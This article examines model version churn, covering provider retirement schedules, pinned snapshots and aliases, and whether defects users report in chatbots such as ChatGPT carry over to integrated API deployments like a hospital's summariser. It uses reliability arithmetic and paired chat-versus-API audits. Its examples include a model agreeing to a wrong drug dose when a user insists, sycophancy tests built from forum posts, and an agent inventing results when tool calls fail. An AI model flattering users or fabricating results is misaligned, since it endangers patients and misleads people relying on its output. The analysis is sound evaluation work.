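# Model version churn and whether lessons from consumer chatbots transfer to integrated AI deployments

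## What chat products and integrated deployments run, and for how long

Model version churn is the frequent replacement of the AI models that run inside software products. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large language models, offer each version for a year or two, then retire it for a newer one. They sell these models in two main forms. Consumer chat products are chatbots for the public, such as ChatGPT and the Claude and Gemini apps. Integrated deployments are models that businesses, hospitals and government bodies build into their own software or operations, where the output feeds other systems or decisions. These deployments usually reach the model through an API, an interface that lets other software call it.

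Chat products and integrated deployments often go by the same model name, which makes it hard to know what a report of a chatbot defect means for an integrated deployment. A defect here is a repeatable unwanted behaviour, whatever part of the system causes it. It carries over if it also occurs in a second deployment, even at a different rate. Whether to expect that depends on what the two systems have in common.

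Suppose that in January 2026 ChatGPT users report that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI first released in 2024, gives the right drug dose when asked but agrees to a wrong one when the user insists. A hospital that also uses GPT-4o has to decide whether the report applies to its own system. Its software sends the model a doctor's notes and receives a draft discharge summary, which a nurse checks and files. Nobody argues with the model in that process, though a doctor's note might well state a wrong dose with confidence. The hospital's software requests gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a version from August 2024, while the ChatGPT users had whatever version OpenAI was serving as GPT-4o that week, with OpenAI's own instructions. Some of them may not have had GPT-4o at all, because in September 2025 ChatGPT began sending emotionally or legally sensitive conversations to a more conservative model, according to TechRadar's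 *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

### The parts of a deployed system

The lowest layer is the base model, the network produced by pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Providers can make several products from one base. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that voice and image generation would not change. Both use a base similar to GPT-4o's, but OpenAI counts them as different models.

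Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for responses that score well. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from this stage, probably including how readily it gives in to an insistent user. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a finished model on their own data, which adds a round of post-training that chatbot users don't encounter.

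A snapshot is one fixed set of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Providers usually identify a snapshot by a date or version number. OpenAI has offered API customers three dated snapshots of GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024, so "GPT-4o" can mean several networks even before anyone adds instructions or tools.

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the provider or deployer places before the user's input. OpenAI writes one for ChatGPT, and the hospital writes its own, which might require a fixed format and forbid any fact that is not in the notes. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and retrieved documents and runs it in repeated steps. The hospital's scaffold fetches the patient's record and files the summary.

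Finally, the serving stack (the hardware, routing and numerical software that run the model) can change while the weights stay the same. When OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model in June 2025, Ted Sanders, a research manager there, wrote that the weights were the same and denied that the company had quantised the model (stored its weights at lower precision to save money), in a comment that Willison (2025) reproduced. Identical weights can still produce different output, because small numerical differences between machines can change which word the model picks, and some providers' postmortems have traced faults to the serving stack alone.

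### What a provider can change

In a chat product, the provider controls all of these layers and can change any of them without the user doing anything. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* tells ChatGPT users that the company regularly introduces new models and retires old ones, and that even subtle changes in responses may affect their work. OpenAI also says in its release notes that it will keep adjusting how long its reasoning models think before they answer. The weights can change while the product name stays the same. For example, Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud platform, lists two versions of gpt-5.2-chat there, dated 11 December 2025 and 10 February 2026.

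A pinned version is a snapshot that the deployer names explicitly, such as the hospital's gpt-4o-2024-08-06, so it stays the same until the provider retires it. Sanders wrote that OpenAI never changed API models silently and would release any changed model under a new name. He allowed one exception, the alias chatgpt-4o-latest. An alias is a model name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot without the deployer changing anything. This one gave API customers the chat product's current GPT-4o.

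Not every alias moves to a new snapshot, and it can be hard for customers to tell which ones will. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarification needed*, a customer asked whether gpt-5-mini would keep working after its only dated snapshot shut down, what it would then point to, and whether switching to the alias was a safe way to migrate. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI listed the same shutdown date for the alias and the snapshot, so switching to the alias would not have avoided the shutdown.

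Pinning a model version fixes the weights but little else. The deployer controls its own system prompt and any scaffold it hosts, while the provider controls the serving stack and any scaffold the provider hosts. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives end dates of 26 August 2026 for the Assistants API, on which many customers' applications ran, and 30 November 2026 for stored prompts and Agent Builder. A customer could keep the same snapshot throughout and still have to rebuild much of the system around it. Pinning doesn't fix even the weights for preview models on Azure, where Microsoft warns customers that it will move all deployments of a preview model to a later version.

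Business editions of chat products change models on the vendor's schedule, though they are easy to mistake for pinned deployments. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu workspaces move to OpenAI's newest models automatically, and older ones remain available for a limited period if the organisation turns them on, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. OpenAI also changes the models behind custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with a customer's own instructions and files added. When one of those models retires, OpenAI moves the custom GPT to the closest current equivalent. If the hospital had built its summariser as a custom GPT, OpenAI would have decided when the weights changed.

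### The early-warning claim

One argument for following chatbot faults anyway is that mass consumer use reveals them before anyone builds the models deeply into other systems. Large numbers of people try things that no test team would think of, and failures in a chat window are relatively low-risk because a person reads each answer before acting on it.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, gives the best statement of the reasoning behind this. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, a system able to match people across cognitive tasks, to arrive in a single leap. In that case, the company argues, little can be learned from today's systems except by treating them with more caution than their abilities warrant. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.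 It therefore follows what it calls iterative deployment. It releases a model, watches how people use and misuse it, and uses what it finds to improve the next generation of safeguards, while society has time to adjust.

OpenAI argues that lessons from one system can carry over to its successor. The early-warning claim also assumes that lessons can carry over from a chat window to a hospital's records software, and either assumption could be wrong even if the other is right. OpenAI qualifies its own argument, describing insights from earlier models, or from different training methods, as "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

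*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) collected several objections, of which Robert Trager's bears most directly on version churn. Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI could always do this, because some of its systems might differ significantly from those it had deployed before, and he was not convinced by the argument that one system's impact would barely differ from the next.

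Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes widely read commentary on AI, raised a similar worry in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, although he agreed that releasing models is helpful on balance for now, given proper precautions. He disputed the assumption that progress is smooth. He argued that there are phase changes between some models, when existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threats, and named GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 as plausible past examples. He would accept iterative deployment only if the developer also uses it to find out when to stop.

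Other critics did not dispute that public use is informative, but objected to how companies get the information or what they do with it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose people to harmful behaviour before anyone has fully mitigated it. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thought the company's text was setting up a burden of proof under which staff would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to hold back a release. His point also matters to the hospital, because scattered complaints from chatbot users are weak evidence, and an organisation that waits for strong evidence will not act on them as an early warning.

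One can check half of Trager's condition against public records. Providers publish the dates when they release and retire models, which show how often versions change but not by how much.

### How long a version lasts

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model. Specialised variants, such as chat or coding models, get at least three months, and preview models may get as little as two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days for publicly released models, and Anthropic's notice in practice is close to that. On 23 November 2026, for example, it announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later.

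Model lifetimes have shortened. Measured from the date in a snapshot's name to its shutdown, OpenAI's June 2023 GPT-4 snapshot lasted three years and four months, compared with about 20 months for o3 and 16 for GPT-5. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5.4 nano, dated March 2026, in April 2027, after just over a year. Anthropic kept Claude 3 Opus for 22 months, and the models it released in 2025 and has since retired for 12 to 14. For most of its current models, Anthropic promises only a year from release.

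Microsoft sets its own model retirement dates on Azure. In June 2026 it planned lifespans of about 18 months for GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but only 12 months for GPT-5.2 and later models. As a result, GPT-5.2 was due to retire in December 2026, before GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

Chat variants turn over faster still. OpenAI sold gpt-5.1 and gpt-5.1-chat-latest as separate API models. It shut down the chat variant on 23 July 2026, while gpt-5.1 runs until 1 April 2027. An organisation that pinned gpt-5.1 was therefore not using the variant made for chat, even while both were available.

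On 23 October 2026, after six months' notice, OpenAI shut down a large group of older models. It had listed 17 entries. Eleven were its own models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, the first GPT-4o snapshot, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini, and the other six covered models that customers had fine-tuned from OpenAI's. Eleven slightly overstates the number, because the same page also lists one of these models, a GPT-4 preview from November 2023, among those already shut down in March.

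At least on OpenAI's own platform, a fine-tuned model cannot run after OpenAI shuts down the snapshot it was trained from. OpenAI calls that snapshot the "base model", a looser use of the term than the one above, because the snapshot has usually already been through post-training. After the shutdown, the customer keeps the training data but loses the model. The replacements OpenAI suggested were ordinary successors without the customer's training. It recommended GPT-5.4 nano as the replacement for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano, then announced on 1 October, three weeks before the fine-tuned model's shutdown, that GPT-5.4 nano would shut down the following April.

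OpenAI was also restricting who could train new fine-tunes. In May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and in July it also excluded those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. It will stop accepting jobs from everyone else on 6 January 2027. So customers who lost a fine-tune on 23 October had less than eleven weeks to train a replacement on the self-serve platform, if they still qualified.

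OpenAI will also remove GPT-5, its mini, nano and pro versions, o3 and o3-pro from its API on 11 December 2026. Several speech models follow on 6 January 2027, the remaining GPT-4o snapshots and GPT-4.1 on 14 January, and a group of realtime and audio models on 20 January. OpenAI announced the 14 January shutdowns only three months ahead, on 14 October, although it states a six-month minimum notice period for generally available models and gave no safety or compliance reason in the entry.

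The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. OpenAI announced GPT-5's shutdown on 11 June 2026, and a table quoted in *Clarification needed* lists gpt-5.5 as the recommended replacement. By August OpenAI was recommending gpt-5.6-sol, and by mid-November gpt-6.1-sol. An organisation that started testing gpt-5.5 immediately could have finished after OpenAI had stopped recommending it.

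OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through the old and new models and compare the results before they switch. It has meanwhile been closing Evals, its own platform for such tests, and pointing users to another tool, Promptfoo. Anthropic's newer Claude models reject non-default settings of temperature, a parameter that controls how random the output is, so a deployer that relied on a low temperature for consistency has to give up that setting to upgrade.

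### GPT-4o after ChatGPT

GPT-4o shows how much chat products and integrated deployments can differ in how long they keep a model. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, then brought it back after complaints from paying users who liked its warmth. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT permanently. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that nothing would change in the API for the time being. The dates since then are listed below; Microsoft's are those it had scheduled as of June 2026.

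| Date | What happens to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes it from ChatGPT |
| 17 February 2026 | OpenAI shuts down the alias chatgpt-4o-latest in the API |
| 3 April 2026 | OpenAI removes it from the custom GPTs of Business, Enterprise and Edu customers |
| 1 October 2026 | Microsoft retires the standard versions on Azure |
| 23 October 2026 | OpenAI shuts down the May 2024 snapshot in the API |
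| 14 January 2027 | OpenAI shuts down the August and November 2024 snapshots |
| 1 October 2027 | Microsoft retires customers' fine-tuned versions on Azure |

The hospital with its August 2024 snapshot can therefore keep running GPT-4o for eleven months after the public has stopped using it, or for more than nineteen if it had fine-tuned the model on Azure. During that time it receives hardly any new warnings from ChatGPT users, because they are finding faults in GPT-5.2 and its successors. It also loses the simplest way to check an old warning. Until 17 February it could have tested the complaint about drug doses on both chatgpt-4o-latest and its own snapshot, but after that date it could test only the snapshot. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models causes this problem for research in general, because researchers lose access to models in the middle of comparative work.

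The opposite mismatch occurred the same spring. On 11 March 2026 ChatGPT dropped GPT-5.1, and OpenAI moved existing conversations to GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. In April Microsoft marked GPT-5.1 as new in Azure Government, its separate cloud for US public bodies and their contractors. A month later GPT-5.1 was still the newest language model on that cloud's schedule. Any fault the public found in GPT-5.4 that spring was therefore in a model that Azure Government customers could not yet use there.

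An organisation that adopts model versions after the public does could get early warning of faults, because the public encounters them first. The warning helps only if the organisation later adopts the version the public complained about, and versions have such short lifetimes that it may skip that one.

### How far organisations lag

Schedules for government deployments give the clearest official record of delay. In February 2025, Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service and features in Azure Government* listed the May 2024 snapshot as its newest GPT-4o, although OpenAI had released two newer ones. It also listed a GPT-4 preview from November 2023 and two versions of GPT-3.5. In May 2026, Microsoft named GPT-4.1 as the replacement for GPT-4o in Azure Government, though ChatGPT had dropped both models on the same day three months earlier.

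The end date for GPT-4.1 also depends on the seller. The snapshot dated 14 April 2025 was due to leave Azure's commercial cloud on 14 October 2026. It leaves OpenAI's own API on 14 January 2027, and is due to run in Azure Government until 14 October 2027, twenty months after ChatGPT users last had GPT-4.1. The order differs from model to model. Microsoft planned to retire o1 on Azure in July 2026 and OpenAI shut it down in October, while Core42's *Model Deprecations and Retirements* lists it as available to the company's customers until 19 November. Anthropic likewise notes that Amazon's Bedrock platform and Google's managed Claude service set their own retirement dates. An organisation that reads about a retirement in the news has to check its own supplier's schedule to learn whether it is affected.

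Deployments for sensitive work do not always run old models. *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026) reports that Microsoft put GPT-5.2 into its Secret and Top Secret clouds on 15 January 2026, five weeks after that version's date. Four months later, the newest model listed for its ordinary government cloud was still GPT-5.1. Delay seems to depend more on each platform's approvals and capacity than on how critical the work is, though a comparison within one company is weak evidence for a general rule.

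Business users of ChatGPT get new models on a schedule much closer to the public's. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, GPT-6.1 Sol began rolling out to individual Pro subscribers on 29 September 2026 and then to other plans, but Enterprise and Edu members got it only if an administrator switched it on. GPT-6 reached Enterprise chat on 7 October without a preview period for administrators. Location and compliance rules still create differences. GPT-6.1 Terra is unavailable to workspaces that need the model to run in the United Arab Emirates. When OpenAI stopped Enterprise customers from creating new custom GPTs in October, it exempted those on FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services.

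All of these records describe what customers are allowed to run. It is harder to establish how many stay on an old version, because providers publish only fragments of that data. In March 2026 Microsoft still offered GPT-4.1 mini as a standard choice in Copilot Studio, its tool for building business assistants, after ChatGPT had dropped it. Microsoft also reported that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, through fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Those figures come from a post encouraging more customers to fine-tune these models, and the post gives no total for judging the share. They do suggest real demand, and Microsoft acted on it. By June 2026 the company had postponed the end of the fine-tuned GPT-4o deployments by six months from the date in the post, 31 March 2027.

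When such customers do upgrade, they skip several versions at once. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-4o in the API is gpt-6-luna. ChatGPT users got there in stages, through GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and several later versions, and could notice what broke at each one. The hospital gets all the changes, and any regressions, in a single migration. Trager's condition, frequent releases with small changes between them, may hold reasonably well for people who use the chatbot every day, but an organisation that pins a version until the provider withdraws it faces rare, large changes.

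## Theory: what two deployments must share for a defect to carry over

The hospital that drafts discharge summaries with GPT-4o could draw three predictions from the complaint about drug doses. Its own system can make the same mistake, will make it about as often, and will cause about as much harm when it does. Each prediction needs different evidence. A single input on which the system makes the mistake is enough to show that it can happen. To predict how often it will happen, the hospital has to know how common such inputs are. The harm depends on what happens to the output afterwards, for example whether the nurse catches a wrong dose before filing the summary.

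The harm a defect does depends on where the model is deployed as well as on how often the defect occurs. A missing bracket in a chatbot's answer doesn't bother the user, but it can stop a program that has to parse the answer. A rude reply upsets a chatbot user but makes no difference to software that only takes a number from the text. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates reliability from safety on these grounds. A system that fails often can be safe if its design prevents any failure from causing serious harm, and a system that meets its reliability target can be unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic.

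### The rate formula

Engineers who assess conventional software estimate how often it will fail from how people use it, and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues for doing the same with language models. The assessor sorts inputs into kinds, multiplies how common each kind is by the chance of failure on it, and adds up the results:

r = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + p₃f₃ + …

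Here r is the deployment's defect rate, p is the share of inputs that are of a given kind, and f is the chance that this configuration fails on an input of that kind. The configuration includes the weights, the system prompt, the scaffold and the serving stack. Reliability engineers call the set of shares the operational profile. A conventional program in a fixed state fails on a given input either every time or never, so f for that input is 1 or 0. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so f can also lie anywhere in between.

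Two deployments with the same f for every kind of input can have different failure rates because their users send different mixes. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested GPT-4o on two sets of reading-comprehension questions. It answered 90.9% correctly on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages) and 55.2% on RACE-H (multiple-choice questions at high-school level). If RACE-H questions make up 10% of someone's use and BoolQ the rest, GPT-4o fails about 13% of the time. If they make up 90%, the same model fails about 41% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H, so the same shift would raise its failure rate only from about 11% to 15%.

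They chose these mixes for illustration and did not measure anyone's actual use. Their table and their description of a graph also disagree about which model did worst on RACE-H, so the example is better evidence for the arithmetic than for a weakness in GPT-4o. The arithmetic shows that a model with the same weights can fail at different rates in two deployments. Even if the rest of the configuration were identical, an organisation could expect the chatbot's failure rate only if its inputs had a similar mix, or if the model failed about equally often on every kind of input.

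The number of known defects in a system is a poor guide to how often it fails. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. ChatGPT could therefore have many known defects and a low failure rate. A defect that occurs too rarely in chat to be noticed could be the main problem in a deployment whose inputs often trigger it.

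The formula also depends on how finely the assessor divides the inputs. Zhao describes an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. "Questions about a dose" is probably too broad a kind for the hospital to use. Chatbot users phrase such questions in many ways, while the hospital's software puts every note into the same template, so the average chance of failure may differ greatly between the two.

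### When a finding can move between settings

The hospital needs to know how likely its own configuration is to fail, but the complaints are about ChatGPT's. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers may reuse a result from one setting in another, a property they call transportability. A result transfers if the researchers know which factors differ between the settings and can adjust for them.

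Their first example is a medical trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New York's population is older, so the average effect there may differ. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, researchers can take the Los Angeles results and reweight them by New York's ages:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z), summed over the age groups z

The asterisk marks New York, y is the outcome, and do(x) means that an experimenter sets the treatment. The formula has the same form as the one for defect rates, with age groups in place of kinds of input.

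Reweighting gives the right answer only if researchers choose the right groups. In the second example, they have recorded language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency has no effect on the outcome, but it is correlated with age, which does. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers learn the language younger, the Los Angeles average applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting it by proficiency would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the average needs adjusting. The recorded data look the same in both cases, so researchers have to know why proficiency differs between the cities as well as by how much.

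Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of causes and effects and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two settings. Leaving a mechanism unmarked assumes that it is the same in both. If they mark every mechanism, nothing carries over and researchers have to start again in the new setting. They complain that the literature on generalising from studies mostly lists "threats" and seldom states the assumptions that would justify a conclusion, partly because a stated assumption invites criticism. A hospital manager who dismisses the dose complaint because ChatGPT is a different product has named a threat, but it would be more useful to say which parts of the two systems would have to match for the complaint to apply.

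If the hospital ran ChatGPT's exact configuration and differed only in what its users sent, it could take the chatbot's chance of failure on each kind of input and reweight it by how often its own users send that kind. In practice the configuration differs too. A different snapshot or a fine-tune can change the chance of failure on any kind of input, so a shared base model is a reason to expect some similarity, but only experiments can show how much. The system prompt also changes these chances, probably more for some inputs than for others. A scaffold that retrieves documents changes both what reaches the model and how the model responds. Knowing more about what users send doesn't correct for any of these differences. The hospital has to measure the chance of failure in its own configuration or give a reason why the difference doesn't affect this defect.

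Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, treat a change of prompt template, retriever or router (the component that chooses which model gets a request) as an experimental intervention, and ask what would have happened without it. Usage logs are often not enough to determine this. If a router sends harder questions to a larger model, that model can look worse in the logs simply because of the questions it got. Complaint counts for GPT-4o have a similar problem, because ChatGPT moves sensitive conversations to a more conservative model, so some of the conversations most likely to go wrong went to another model. More data does not necessarily help. Frauen and colleagues give the example of an automated grader that favours long answers, where grading more answers only makes the wrong estimate more precise.

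Evaluators can test some transport assumptions directly. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes a method that learns to predict an expensive grader's scores from cheap ones on one configuration, then checks whether the average prediction error is still zero on others. The error was still zero for a clone of the original, a premium model and a version with a changed prompt, but predictions for a deliberately unhelpful version were too high by 0.31 on average. This is evidence about grading, not defects, but a deployer could use the same kind of check. The deployer would need expensive grades for some of its own system's outputs, which published accounts of a chatbot can't provide.

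### The layers between model and user

Much of what differs between a chatbot and an integrated deployment lies between the model and the person using it. Neumann and Singh argue in *Caught in the Cascade* that auditors of AI systems overlook these intermediate components. Some audits test the general-purpose model and others test the finished application, but few examine how memory, system prompts, document stores and safety filters interact.

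They illustrate this with an imaginary mental-health chatbot. A user writes that they are feeling overwhelmed. The memory function adds the user's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, which leads the chatbot, following its therapeutic guidelines, to treat the remark as a workplace problem. A safety filter then combines these signals and escalates the case as possible burnout. A test of the model alone would show that it can recognise distress, and a test of the application would show the final intervention, but neither would show how a remark about a stressful day became a high-priority case.

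A later paper, *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026), sorts what these components do into five types. A component can add information, change how the model processes it, bring in the individual user's context, block content, or change how the result is presented. These effects can amplify, dampen or cancel one another, so a component that passes its own test may still cause problems when combined with others.

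In terms of the rate formula, some middle layers change the input before the model receives it, so the mix of inputs reaching the model is not the mix that people typed. Others act on the output, so the model's error may never reach the user. A filter in ChatGPT can hide a defect that API customers see, and a customer's own filter can hide one that ChatGPT users complain about. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in systems where several models pass work to each other. A later model may correct an earlier one's error, pass it on, or turn it into a different error. Running several copies of the last model does not help if they all receive the same wrong input.

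A deployer can measure how often its finished application fails by testing it on representative inputs, without knowing how the layers combine. Neumann and Singh more or less concede this but reply that such a test does not explain the failures. Predicting whether a defect will carry over requires that explanation, because a fault in ChatGPT's memory function does not affect a hospital that doesn't use it. No single party knows how every layer works. OpenAI may not know what the hospital's scaffold does to a doctor's note, and the hospital cannot inspect ChatGPT's routing.

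Neither paper measures the size of these effects. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to chatbots and APIs, where the hidden layers include routing, retrieval, rules for using tools, personalisation and processing of the finished answer.

### A defect that depends on failed tool calls

A defect can appear at very different rates in two deployments even when the failure chance is the same. Suppose a model invents a result in one of every 1,000 failed tool calls, such as when a database doesn't respond, and never at other times. Suppose also that failed calls occur in 1% of turns in a chat product, but in 30% of steps when the same model runs as an agent, working through a task in repeated steps with tools. The model would then invent results about 30 times as often per agent step as per chat turn.

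The chat product then shows the defect once per 100,000 turns (0.01 × 0.001), and the agent shows it 30 times per 100,000 steps (0.30 × 0.001). If one agent run takes 200 steps, the expected number of invented results per run is 0.06. The chance of at least one is 5.8% if the steps are independent, and at most 6% if they are not. A ten-turn chat has a chance of about one in 10,000. Zhao's advice to settle the unit of assessment first matters here because the organisation cares whether a whole run goes wrong, and a rate per step can make that risk look small.

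The example assumes that the rate of one invented result per 1,000 failed calls holds in both deployments. That might be wrong for the same reason that language proficiency was a bad substitute for age. Suppose the model invents results only when a tool returns nothing, not when it returns an error message. If a tenth of the failed calls in chat are empty, the model invents a result in one of every 100 empty calls. If half of the agent's failed calls are empty, its rate is 150 per 100,000 steps, five times the earlier estimate, and about a quarter of 200-step runs will contain an invented result. An analyst who recorded only that a call failed, and not how, would miss this difference.

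The 30% also depends partly on the agent itself. An agent that writes bad database queries causes its own failed calls, and one that keeps retrying causes more of them. Pearl and Bareinboim's third example deals with a factor that the treatment affects, and there the researchers have to measure how that factor responds to the treatment in the new setting. For the agent, this means counting failed calls in its own logs and recounting them after every model change.

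### What silence is worth

Suppose instead that the chat product has run for a million turns without showing the defect. When a number of independent trials produce no failures, the standard 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. If the turns are independent, this puts the chat product's failure rate below roughly 0.3 per 100,000 turns. The same bound may not hold for the agent's steps.

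But only 10,000 of those turns included a failed call, and the other 990,000 could not have triggered the defect. The bound is therefore 3 in 10,000 failed calls. Since 30% of the agent's steps include a failed call, the agent's bound is 9 per 100,000 steps, 30 times higher than the naive calculation gave. Over a 200-step run, the chance that the defect occurs at least once could be as high as 1.8%, rather than 0.06%.

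Ten thousand relevant cases are still enough to rule out the defect in the earlier example, which would have appeared about ten times, but not a defect that occurs in one of every 10,000 failed calls. That rarer defect has a 37% chance of not appearing in the million turns, yet an organisation that ran the agent 1,000 times a day would get about six invented results each day. If the chat product had no tools, the million turns would include no relevant cases and so would give no bound on the defect's rate.

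Tunctürk and colleagues had the model Qwen2.5-VL-3B read chemical hazard codes from images of a regulator's web pages. It made no errors in 20 runs on substances with one code but failed in 30 of 70 runs on substances with several. Someone who looked up only single-code substances could have concluded that the model was dependable. The 20 runs covered just two substances, so they are weak evidence that the model is dependable even on single-code pages.

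An absence of reports is even weaker evidence if people overlook failures. If chatbot users notice and report only a tenth of the invented results, the 10,000 relevant cases count as 1,000, and the agent's bound rises to 90 per 100,000 steps. Zhao cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which participants missed some of the models' errors, particularly on difficult questions. The bound also depends on the cases being independent, and 10,000 failed calls during one database outage may be little more than one test repeated many times.

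A clean record is also evidence about a particular configuration. According to Zhao, a change to the weights, system prompt, retrieval, filters, caching or routing can make earlier evidence less relevant or invalidate it. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues accept that an old system's failure history can inform the assessment of its replacement. They note that engineers have long argued this way about mechanical equipment, but that the argument is harder to make for software. So when a provider replaces a chat model after a few months, the old version's turns without an observed failure count as evidence for the new version only if there is some reason to think the new one is no worse on the same inputs.

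One confirmed failure shows that the configuration can fail, whether or not the input that caused it is typical. Zhao distinguishes tests meant to find faults, which favour difficult and suspicious inputs, from tests meant to estimate how often a system will fail in use, which have to resemble that use. Public chatbot use is good at finding faults, and to that extent the claim that it gives early warning is right. The failure rates it shows apply only to the inputs that chatbot users send. Replaying recorded chats through a new model has the same limit.

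The hospital should therefore treat the dose complaint as a warning that its own deployment may have the defect, but not as proof, because its snapshot or system prompt may prevent the mistake. It could run a small test by putting a confidently stated wrong dose into 100 realistic, varied notes and counting the summaries that repeat it without comment. If none does, the hospital can be 95% confident that the defect affects less than about 3% of such notes. If one note in 500 normally contains a wrong dose, the defect would then occur in fewer than about 6 in 100,000 summaries.

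## Paired audits of chat interfaces and APIs

A hospital that tests its own summaries learns about one system. Several research teams have made a more general comparison by sending the same prompts to a chat product and to the API model that seems closest to it. Because the prompts are the same, a different mix of inputs can't explain a difference in the results. These paired audits hold the shares p in the rate formula constant and look for differences in the failure chances f.

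Most of the teams started from the reverse of the hospital's problem. Researchers usually test models through an API because that is easier to automate, while the public uses the chat product. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or praise a user too much, and in 96% of them the researchers worked mainly through APIs. Wang and colleagues use the term context validity for whether a measurement made in one setting also holds in another. This is a form of transportability, and it matters just as much when applying chatbot complaints to an API model.

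### Nine benchmarks on seven chat products

Wang and colleagues compared the chat interfaces and APIs of seven systems: ChatGPT with GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude with Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast and thinking modes. They drew questions from nine benchmarks and asked each one five times through the chat interface and five times through the API between March and May 2026. Because chat interfaces are slow to automate, the researchers cut the six general-knowledge and reasoning benchmarks from 28,659 questions to the 858 most informative. They added 200 questions on social bias, 200 on expert facts, and 100 pairs of posts that test for sycophancy.

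The posts come from AITA, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each pair has an original post, whose narrator the forum judged not to be in the wrong, and a version rewritten from the other party's point of view. If a model sides with both narrators, its answers favor whoever is asking.

The team used accounts on the same subscription tier within each provider and turned off memory, personalisation and tools such as web search. They could not turn off Gemini's search, so they told it not to search in both the chat interface and the API. Their software held each question until every chat window and API request was ready, then submitted them all within seconds, so a model update was unlikely to fall between them. They stripped the formatting from chat answers and graded both sets the same way.

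In the methods section, they write that every question had a fresh chat, but in an appendix they write that the 200 social-bias questions were asked one after another in a single session. When they repeated that benchmark with fresh chats on two of the products, the scores fell only slightly, from 84.0% to 83.1% for Claude Haiku and from 93.9% to 93.7% for ChatGPT. The shared session therefore probably did not cause the gap on that benchmark.

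On average, the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher than the chat product (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). It scored higher for all seven systems, with gaps ranging from 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) to 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). The table gives the average scores for each benchmark. The last column shows how closely the systems' API ranking matched their chat ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

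| Benchmark | API score (%) | Chat score (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science exams) | 99.0 | 98.6 | 0.32 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 98.7 | 97.0 | 0.07 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 94.4 | 93.5 | 0.75 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 94.7 | 93.2 | 0.11 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 92.0 | 89.1 | 0.96 |
| WinoGrande (resolving an ambiguous sentence) | 93.8 | 88.5 | 0.50 |
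| BBQ (social bias) | 93.3 | 91.1 | 0.46 |
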